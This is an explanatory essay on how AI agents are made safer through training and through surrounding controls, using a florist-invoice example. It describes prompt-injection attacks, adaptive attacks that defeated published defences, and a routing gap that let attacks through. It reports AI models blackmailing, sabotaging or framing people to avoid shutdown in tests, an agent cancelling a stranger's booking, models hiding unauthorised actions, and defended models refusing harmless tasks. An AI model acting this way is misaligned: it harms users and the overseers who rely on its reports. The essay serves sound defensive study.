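# Safety controls inside an AI model and in the system around it

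## Agents, how they cause harm, and where a control can sit

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and takes actions through other software, such as sending mail, running code or moving money. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person can still decide whether to act on it, but an agent that goes wrong may have acted already. Developers can make agents safer in two broad ways, by training the model so that it tends to behave well or by building a system around it that limits what it can do, whatever it tries. Companies that sell agents generally use both, and people who work on agents disagree about how much protection either can provide.

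Such agents are now consumer products. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal assistants, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that detects a price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier and starts a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, and that dots will soon have their own email addresses.

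So an assistant that can read its user's mail, send mail and make payments is ordinary. Suppose its user types "pay the florist's invoice that came this morning".

### One turn of the loop

A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The text it is given in a call is its context. The model processes this text as tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens one call can hold. On its own, a model can only write text, so it cannot open a mailbox or pay anyone.

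A tool is a function in ordinary software, such as "search mail" or "make payment". To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and the details it needs. The harness is the software that builds the model's input, reads its output and carries out the tool calls. The model and the harness together make up the agent.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The invoice assistant would go through the same steps:

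1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions from the company that runs the assistant (the system prompt), a description of each tool, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes a tool call: search this morning's mail for an invoice from a florist.
3. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the prompt, including the full text of the florist's mail, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
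4. The model writes a second tool call: pay £180 to the account number on the invoice.
5. The harness makes the payment and adds the bank's confirmation to the prompt.
6. The model writes a message with no tool call in it, "I've paid the florist". That ends the turn, and control returns to the user.

Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. The prompt grows with each call, and the next turn starts from the whole history, until the harness has to replace that history with something shorter to fit the context window. An email the agent read at the start can therefore still be in its context many steps later.

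Nobody wrote steps 2 and 4 in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that an agent differs from older software because the model decides how to reach the user's goal instead of following a script. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, contrasts this design with an agentic workflow, in which the developer fixes the order of the steps and the model fills in some of them. Even in a workflow, the software around the model mattered a great deal. Liu cites a result in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, went from 48.1% to 95.1% on a set of coding problems once developers ran it in a loop. The meaning of "harness" is not quite settled. Anthropic uses the word for the instructions and guardrails that a model works under, while Bolin and Liu use it for the software that runs the loop. The software sense is more useful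 for working out where a control sits.

Only the harness acts, in steps 3 and 5. Other software can inspect, change or reject the model's written request before it has any effect on the world.

From step 3 on, the prompt holds the florist's words in the same sequence of tokens as the user's. Prompt formats mark where text comes from. Bolin lists four roles, "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant", in falling order of priority. But the model processes everything together, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other companies, stresses that nothing at the source separates instructions from data. Untrusted data is anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator could have written, so the florist's mail is untrusted even if the florist is honest.

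### Four sources of harm

It helps to sort the ways an agent can cause harm by who, if anyone, intends it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, sorts risks this way because the defences against a bad person and a bad AI system differ so much.

The user may intend harm. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies give the invented example of an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has write access everywhere, so it installs the patch and deletes the logs. A user of the invoice assistant with access to an employer's bank account could ask it to pay a bill for work that nobody did.

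In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent will read, so that the agent serves the outsider instead of its user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on the ChatGPT app for Mac in which a passage planted in a document or web page caused the app to save instructions in its long-term memory. From then on, the app sent all of the user's conversations to the attacker's server.

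The model may pursue something nobody asked for. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, retell an Australian news report about a user who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this by removing the person at the front of the waitlist, and could not restore the booking when the user objected. The agent was still working for its user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, calls this overeager behaviour and distinguishes it from misalignment, in which the model has a goal of its own.

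The agent may also make a mistake. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. Similarly, an assistant whose user buys from two florists could pay the wrong one.

The line between misaligned and mistaken systems is not sharp. Shah and colleagues say a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, while a mistaken one does not realise what it is doing. They define "knowingly" broadly enough to include even an instinctive bias left by training. By that definition the gym agent is probably misaligned, but it depends on what the agent understood about the stranger whose place it took. Lu and Bengio list the case both as a failure of the model, which reached a stated goal by a route nobody wanted, and as a failure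 of the gym's software, which accepted the cancellation.

Other lists use different categories. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* groups mistakes and misaligned aims as "model misbehavior". The auto mode article leaves out the malicious user, presumably because the tool it describes replaces that user's own approval. Shah and colleagues add structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and AI systems. By their definition, no change to a single system's safety controls would have prevented these risks.

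### Three versions of the invoice

The florist's invoice can reach the assistant in three forms.

In case A it is genuine. The florist sent it, the account number is the florist's, and the user wants the payment to go through. A control that blocks the payment has also failed, because the user has to pay the bill by hand.

In case B the invoice is the same, but the mail also contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. This is a plain prompt injection, and the user's request gives no reason to forward anything. *AI Security Lecture 4* (Popa, 2026), from a course at Berkeley, describes a very similar attack on an assistant that has mail and payment tools and is asked to summarise new messages. In a mail, the attacker tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and pay $1,000.

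In case C the mail contains no instruction. It looks like the florist's invoice and asks for the right amount, but the account number belongs to a thief. An outsider causes the harm, as in case B, but here by planting a false fact and not by changing the assistant's purpose. The assistant is still trying to do what its user asked, and it pays the thief by honest mistake. The tool calls in cases A and C differ only in the account number. Whether the payment is right or a theft depends on who owns that account, information that isn't in the mail.

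### Where a control sits and how it decides

A model-level control changes what the model tends to do, chiefly through training. A system-level control sits outside the model and limits what its outputs can bring about. If the model writes the worst tool call it could, a model-level control can do nothing more, but a system-level control can still act before the call takes effect.

Training has to address each source of harm separately, teaching the model to refuse a malicious user, to ignore planted text and to ask when it is unsure. But a rule in the surrounding system that stops all mail to unknown addresses applies whoever or whatever prompted the mail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to prevent prohibited actions "regardless of their cause".

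Published sources use similar terms but group the same controls differently. NIST, the US standards agency, counts writing prompts as a system-level control in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Anthropic's article on containment puts system prompts under the model, together with classifiers, which are models trained or instructed to sort inputs into categories such as "safe" and "dangerous". Shah and colleagues count monitoring by classifiers as system-level. Lu and Bengio place supervisory models at the model level, and Popa groups classifiers with training as "reasoning based" defences.

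Much of this confusion comes from mixing up where a control sits with how it decides, which can be by a fixed rule or by a learned judgement. Anthropic groups prompts and classifiers together by how they decide, since both depend on a model's judgement. Shah and colleagues go by location and put classifiers outside the model because they watch its behaviour from there.

The test for the second distinction is whether anyone can read a control's rule and work out its answer to a request that nobody has tried yet. A fixed rule passes, though it may still be a bad rule. A screening model's line between "allow" and "block" comes out of training, and an attacker can look for wording that falls on the other side. People often describe the distinction as deterministic against probabilistic, but *Before the Tool Call* (2026) points out that a screening model may also give the same answer every time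 if developers switch off the randomness in its output.

Four common controls show how the two questions combine:

| Control | Where it sits | What decides | Example for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | In the model's context | The model's learned judgement | "Never forward mail to an address the user has not mentioned" |
| Classifier that screens actions | Outside, between tool call and action | A second model's learned judgement | A model compares the proposed payment with the user's request and answers "allow" or "block" |
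| Permission rule | Outside, between tool call and action | A fixed rule | The harness refuses any payment above £500 |
| Virtual machine | Outside, around the programs the agent runs | A fixed rule | A program that opens the attached invoice can see one folder and no passwords |

The system prompt misleads people because it can read like a fixed rule but takes effect only if the model follows it. An engineer can write one without training the model, which may be why NIST puts it at the system level. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes norms in a prompt as "enforced by the very entity being protected". Codex has the same restriction in both the prompt and a sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's shell commands run. Bolin explains that its harness adds a message to the prompt describing the sandbox, including which folders the agent may write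 to. The sandbox would restrict those commands even without the message, but the message alone would work only if the model followed it.

Claude Code's auto mode combines a classifier with permission rules. Anthropic extends it to most users on its paid plans in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading a file or editing one inside the project folder. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and any content the agent has read, so that neither can influence the classifier's decision.

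A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. It limits what an agent running inside it can access, whatever the purpose of the agent's actions. In the first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the virtual machine contained the folder the user had chosen and little else from the user's computer, and passwords stayed outside. Controls like this limit the agent's reach, meaning the most damage it could do with the access it has. Engineers often call this the blast radius.

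Some controls don't fit into a single category. Popa describes dynamic policies, in which a model reads the user's request and works out which tools the task needs, and ordinary code then switches off the others. The policy comes from a model's learned judgement, but a fixed mechanism enforces it. Auto mode also scans web pages and files for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to the context when it finds something suspicious. The scanner runs outside the model, but the warning works only by changing what the model does next, so its effect is at the model level. When a harness stops to ask "pay £180 to this account?", a rule triggers the question, but the answer depends on a person's judgement, which is neither a fixed rule nor a trained model. NIST puts human oversight in its own category.

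## How safety is trained into a model

How reliably a model follows its system prompt depends on its training, which happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and so picks up language, facts and many ways a character in a text might behave. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Most safety training happens in the last two stages, and the methods differ mainly in which examples they use and how they score answers.

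### Refusing harmful requests

The simplest method is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. Developers collect such requests, pair each with a good refusal and fine-tune the model on the pairs. They also have people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and train a preference model to predict which answer the judges would choose. The preference model then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. The training data also includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model trained only on refusals learns to refuse too much.

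Refusal training deals with the malicious user as long as the request reveals the harm. If someone asks the invoice assistant to pay a fake bill before the boss notices, the model has a reason to refuse, but it has no such reason if the same person only says "pay this invoice".

Refusals learned in chat don't automatically carry over to agents. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that nearly all the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools, which had been enough for chatbots. But in fictional tests where the models had tools, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

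Refusing also trades off against being useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's agent tests. Those tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. The model also helped most often with legitimate security work and with tasks that could serve an attacker or a defender. The two results are probably linked, since malicious and legitimate requests can look much alike.

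### Ranking text by its source

Refusal training helps little in case B, because a user might ask an assistant to forward a mailbox. The request is harmful here only because it came in an email from someone else. The model has to learn to treat the same words differently depending on who wrote them.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 to rank its sources, with the system prompt at the top, the user below it and text from tools at the bottom. In some examples without conflicts, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" between the system prompt and the user's message, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked ones. They treated every instruction in web pages and tool results as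 a conflict. The model also became better at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, although the training included none. However, it sometimes refused harmless requests.

A ranking helps only if the model can tell where each piece of text came from, and an attacker can write an email that imitates the markers around a user's message. In *StruQ* (2024), Sizhe Chen and colleagues prevented this with ordinary code that puts the user's request and the outside data in separate parts of the prompt, marks each part with reserved tokens and deletes any copy of those tokens from the data. The model still has to learn to ignore instructions in the data, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples in which the data contained a planted instruction and the correct answer ignored it.

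*SecAlign*, by an overlapping group, keeps the marking and changes the training. StruQ shows the model only the right answer, while SecAlign shows it the wrong one too and trains it to prefer the right one. Each example has an input $x$ with a planted instruction in its data, a good answer $y_w$ that does what the user asked, and a bad answer $y_l$ that does what the planted instruction asked. In case B, $y_w$ pays the florist and $y_l$ forwards the mailbox. Training makes this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

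$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability given by a frozen copy from before this training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start, both fractions are 1 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

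In the researchers' tests, SecAlign kept the success rate of planted instructions below 10%, even for attacks more elaborate than those in its training data. Developers of newer models build on the same ideas. The ranked roles that Bolin lists for Codex are a form of instruction hierarchy. In late 2025, Anthropic described how it plants instructions in simulated web pages during reinforcement learning and rewards Claude for recognising and ignoring them.

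### How often planted instructions still work

In May 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark that Gray Swan, a security company, built to test attacks on AI agents. Attacks succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker changes the attack based on what has failed.

If the 100 attempts were independent and each had a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The measured figure is lower, which seems odd because an attacker who learns from failure should do better than one who doesn't.

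Rounding could explain it. A true rate of 0.05% would give about 5% after 100 independent attempts, and a rate of 0.15% would give about 14%. The 0.1% is also an average over many scenarios. If one scenario in a thousand always failed and the others never did, the rate would still be 0.1% after 100 attempts. Such differences between scenarios lower the rate after 100 attempts, while the attacker's learning raises it. The comparison can't separate the two effects, so it doesn't show how much adapting helped. Measuring how well a model resists a persistent attacker requires testing it against one.

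Figures for an older model show the unevenness more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. Rounding can't explain a gap that large, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

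Anthropic published results from several tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The detectors in the last column inspect tool output before the model acts on it, so the second-to-last column comes closer to measuring the effect of training alone.

| Test | Attacks | Success without detectors | Success with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 1,804 stored attacks | 0.1% on one attempt, 1.0% after 15 | Not part of the test |
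| Coding, earlier attacker | From a program trained on the same 40 scenarios | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | From a program trained for longer, on more varied attacks | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% |
| Operating a computer's screen | From a program tuned to the 14 test cases | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Browsing | Developed against Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.64% of attempts | 0%, with a classifier on actions as well |

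For a single model, attacks succeed between less than 0.1% and 57% of the time, depending on the task and the attacker. Neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary use. The low one comes from stored attacks that people wrote with other models in mind, and Anthropic warns that fixed collections can give a false sense of security. The high one comes from coding attackers that had practised on the same scenarios used in the test and got 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices.

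The coding results also depend on a second model. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Anthropic's system passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It passed on about 64% of requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through the older model, so the control against hacking had weakened the defence against these attacks. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack, but the model may be less robust than this suggests, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. Against the same attacker, Claude Opus 5 failed in about 91% of attempts, and some of those attacks succeeded against Opus 5 itself.

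Other companies' models generally did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark. The strongest, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacks came directly through chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content, as in case B.

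Better resistance to prompt injection doesn't guarantee progress on other harms. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reported for it, but it refused malicious users least often.

### Training on principles and their reasons

The methods above teach a model what to do in a certain kind of situation. A developer can also train it on general principles and the reasons for them, hoping it will work out what to do in other situations. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is about 20,000 words long, describes the values and character the company wants the model to have. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, discuss how the company uses it in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

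Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the reasons make a difference. They used honeypots, scenarios that give a model a goal and a tempting but wrong way to reach it. In one, the model reads in company email that an engineer is about to shut it down and that the engineer is having an affair. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime, and averaged the three rates. Pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail research, so that research was not in the model's pretraining data.

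The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. The average rate fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the examples closely resembled the test.

They then produced the transcripts differently, adding a passage to the model's system prompt that urged it, for example, to admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They deleted this passage before training so that the model would learn to respond that way without the reminder. The assistant in these transcripts still passed up the wrong option, but it was more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice. Training on the best version brought the rate down to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data brought it to about 1%.

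The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical problem and the assistant gives a careful answer. Three million tokens of these conversations, which contained no honeypots, worked as well as 85 million tokens of honeypots. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in its context. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

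The "reasons" in these experiments are explanations the model writes for the user, because the researchers had switched off its separate private reasoning. Training on such explanations clearly changed the model's behavior, but it is harder to establish whether the model now acts because of them.

### How far training carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation an agent will meet, so safety depends heavily on how the model behaves in unfamiliar ones. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate was near zero. In situations very different from those examples, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Training a model on scenarios close to a test can make the test misleading, because it removes the behavior that testers look for but may leave the cause in place.

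Kutasov and colleagues think the original cause was a gap in safety training. In their view, a model in a situation that its safety training did not cover falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI in such a story would behave, and many science fiction stories feature a dangerous AI. Some of their results fit this explanation well. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not aimed at blackmail.

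This improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers also made the training more varied by adding tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to ordinary refusal exercises. The model then improved faster on the honeypots, even though the tools were of no use for the tasks.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also found that the documents a model is trained on before fine-tuning affect what it learns from fine-tuning. They trained models on documents about the behaviour their developer intended, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models fine-tuned on the same examples could end up with different values if the documents differed.

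In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the researchers chose failures that public benchmarks already measured, and an agent in ordinary use may fail in ways nobody has measured.

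In *Interpretability team priorities update*, about the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also notes that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

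Kutasov and colleagues also observed poor generalisation when they trained on examples close to the test, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They found that Opus 4.5 still gave different answers when asked what it believed than when asked what Claude believed, a sign that the model had not fully taken on the character. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in exercises that reward cheating.

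Still, Lindsey's assessment should be given a lot of weight. Anthropic had used the new techniques on every production model since Opus 4.5, so the problems Lindsey describes in December 2026 presumably remain in models trained with them. Kutasov and colleagues tested mostly small and mid-sized models, using a few fictional scenarios and a limited set of audits. Their experiments show that some training carries over much further than other training, but they don't provide a way to predict how far it will carry over to a new situation.

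### What a trained model can do that a rule cannot

Even with these gaps, training can do things that no outside rule can, because a rule covers only what its author thought of. Someone setting up the agent in the gym case might have limited its spending or kept it away from passwords, but would probably not have thought to forbid cancelling a stranger's booking. A model can judge how an action affects people, and a well-trained one could have recognized that the stranger would lose a place.

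Some tasks also change too much for anyone to write the rules beforehand. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent fixing a faulty program, where nobody can know at the start which files it will need to read, change or run. They mainly advocate system-level defences, but conclude that a learned model has to make certain security decisions. They would limit the model to answering narrow questions about structured information, which leaves an attacker less room to influence it.

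In other places there may be no outside check. For example, an agent on someone's own computer may have no sandbox around it, and Anthropic accepts that the model then has to make up for the missing protection. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which an advanced AI system could go rogue and succeed. Outside controls have by then failed or were never there, so safety depends on the system's motives. Carlsmith aims to shape those motives well enough that the system behaves safely even so. It is a separate question whether anyone should rely on a trained tendency when an attacker is looking for exceptions.

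In case A of the florist's invoice example, the model has to take the amount and the account number from the email without following instructions in it. A model trained to disregard everything in an email would leave the bill unpaid. In case B, the model also has to ignore the request to forward the mailbox, as SecAlign and its successors train models to do. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tried a thousand such assistants would get one mailbox on average. An attacker who had refined the attack on that assistant beforehand could get many more.

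Case C contains no planted instruction, so SecAlign's method has no bad answer to make less likely. A model with good judgement could still help by looking up last month's invoice, noticing that the account number has changed and asking the user before paying, even without a rule about changed account numbers. But if this is the florist's first invoice, the mailbox has no earlier number to compare, and no training would let the model determine who owns the account.

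## Whether a trained tendency can be a security boundary

A security boundary is a point in a system that certain actions or data cannot cross, whatever input an attacker chooses. That is a stricter standard than a low failure rate. For agents, Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, put it this way: forbidden actions do not happen even when an attacker picks the text that the agent reads. They and several other researchers argue that training cannot meet the standard. The argument has four premises:

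1. Instructions and data reach the model through one channel.
2. Any rule a model learns has a miss rate above zero, meaning that it lets some share of harmful attempts through.
3. Attackers can search for the misses.
4. Whether an action is allowed depends on facts the model does not see, such as what authority the user granted.

### One channel for instructions and data

Databases once had a similar weakness. Websites pasted visitors' text into database commands, so a visitor could type something that the database would then run. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that language models may never get an equivalent fix, because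 a model only predicts the next token and enforces no boundary between instructions and data.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that the problem is unavoidable. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses the same table of embeddings for the whole prompt. The word "pay" starts out as the same numbers whether the user or the florist wrote it. Now suppose an ideal observer sees one representation from inside the model and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

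$$P_e^{*} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right)$$

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of trusted and untrusted text representations. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the observer is wrong 1% of the time, and the error is zero only when there is no overlap.

This result is weaker than it sounds. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but a model's later layers combine each token with its position and the text around it, and Pant and colleagues assume without proof that these richer representations also overlap. The assumption is plausible because attacks keep working, but attacks on existing models don't prove that the overlap exists in all models.

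A model can still tell the user's words from outside text when both share a channel, because markers separate them. Although Bhattarai and Vu argue that attackers can imitate these markers, since they are tokens too, StruQ already prevents this by deleting forged markers. The remaining weakness is that nothing forces the model to act on a genuine marker.

Pant and colleagues exclude some designs from their theorem, such as a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate networks with a narrow connection between them, or one with a built-in block that stops untrusted text from influencing certain computations. These designs change the model itself, so the argument applies to training a standard model, not to every safety measure inside a model.

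Even a perfect separation would not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data can do damage through the details of a tool call even if the agent follows no outside instructions, as the thief's account number does in case C.

### Whether the miss rate can reach zero

Bhattarai and Vu state the second premise as a theorem. If a system separates commands from data only by what the text contains and what the model computes from it, then some text has a non-zero probability of making the model treat data as a command. They only sketch the proof, arguing that because the attacker and the learned rule both work with text, the attacker can always write something the rule misclassifies.

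Taken literally, "non-zero probability" is a very weak condition. A standard language model gives every possible next token some probability above zero, so unless the software cuts off the unlikely ones, any tool call has a tiny chance of appearing even without an attacker. A chance of one in a trillion would satisfy the theorem but be too small to matter in practice. A model could avoid misses entirely by never calling a tool, but then it would be useless.

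The more serious problem is that nobody can establish how small the miss rate is. Pant and colleagues observe that a developer trains on a finite number of examples, while an attacker can write the same request in endlessly many ways, such as in another encoding or with meaningless text added. Testing also covers only a finite number of examples. If 3,000 independent test attacks all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 0.1%, but only for attacks drawn in the same way as the test attacks, and a real attacker has no reason to choose attacks that way.

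A fixed rule outside the model can also fail, because ordinary software has bugs. Bhattarai and Vu's guarantee for such rules holds only if the developer implements them correctly and every action passes through them. But a developer can read a rule that refuses payments above £500, test the code around it and fix a fault permanently. After retraining a model against one attack, the developer still doesn't know which other attacks work.

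### What a search costs the attacker

An average miss rate describes accidents reasonably well, but attackers do not choose their inputs at random. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that if the separation between instructions and data is only probabilistic, an attacker can run an optimiser to find cases where it fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke all 12 of the published defences they tested by adapting their attacks to each one. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

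Miss rates have been falling, as the results for recent Claude models show, and this raises the attacker's cost per success. Suppose one planted email in a thousand succeeds and each success brings in £200. The average return is 20p an email, far more than an email costs to send. If only one in a million succeeds, the return falls to 0.02p an email, and mass attacks may stop being profitable. The same improvement gives less protection to a company whose mailbox is worth millions to a competitor, because that attacker can afford many more attempts.

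Searching for an attack that works can also expose the attacker. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. But if the assistant is a consumer product, the attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own mailbox. The victim then sees only the finished attack, though the company that runs the assistant might notice the practice.

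So the premise holds, although searching takes effort. Better training makes an attack harder, which is a real benefit, but a defender still does not know how much effort a determined attacker would need.

### Permission that is not in the text

The remaining premise, according to Bhattarai and Vu, is that authorisation depends on the setting in which an agent works, not on the text it reads. This applies even when nobody plants anything. The same instruction, "Forward these files to Sam", may be a routine request in one company and a serious breach in another.

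*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a similar point about chatbots. In a phishing email, a scammer might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The email's text is ordinary, and the harm is in the attachment, which isn't shown to the model that writes the text. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write such emails for anyone, including marketers.

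Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to prompt injection. They also list exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful no matter who asks for it. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The examples in the original essay support Cullen's view better than they support the essay's own title.

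Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, give the argument a formal version for agents. Let $A$ be the authority the user granted and $\text{auth}(a)$ the authority that an action $a$ uses. They split safe behaviour into three conditions:

- Competence, $C(a)$: the action does what the user intended.
- Restraint, $R(a)$: the action stays within the granted authority, so $\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$.
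- Resistance, $B(a)$: the action does not obey a malicious request or a planted instruction.

An action is safe in their sense only if all three hold. The usual safety score depends only on a request's label and whether the model refused. It gives a point for refusing a request labelled malicious or complying with one labelled benign.

Such a score cannot detect excess authority. Suppose two assistants each pay the florist £180, one using a tool that can pay only this florist and the other using a tool with full control of the bank account. Both get the point for complying with a benign request, so their scores are the same, even though only the first stayed within the authority that the user granted.

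The proof is correct, but it is about a score and doesn't show that a model can't learn restraint. Developers could build training tasks in which they know what authority the user granted, and reward the model for staying within it. Li and Zhao also claim that no training objective can teach a model to act safely, because intent and authority are missing from its input, but that would follow only if the input could never include them.

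### The studies behind the numbers

Li and Zhao support their position with three of their own studies, two of them written with other colleagues. The results are striking but need careful reading.

Some models trained to resist prompt attacks seem to have learned what attacks in their training data looked like, rather than what makes a request harmful. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two harmless questions in one prompt. On a general knowledge test, a Llama 3 model trained with the StruQ defence refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. The original model refused 0.5% and 4%. Adding a single word that is common in attacks, such as "override", also made some defended models refuse harmless prompts more often.

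In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested agents on 97 harmless tasks. The four Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ or SecAlign failed at the first step on 46–77% of the tasks (47–77% in the paper's summary), compared with 2–3% for the original models. The trained models had not read any outside text by that step, so they weren't reacting to an attack. The StruQ models mostly wrote malformed tool calls, while the SecAlign models refused. One SecAlign model was asked to find a quarterly report and replied that it could not work with file systems, although it had a tool for listing files.

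| Model | Failed at the first step | Finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 3% | 87% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 77% | 80% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 47% | 64% |
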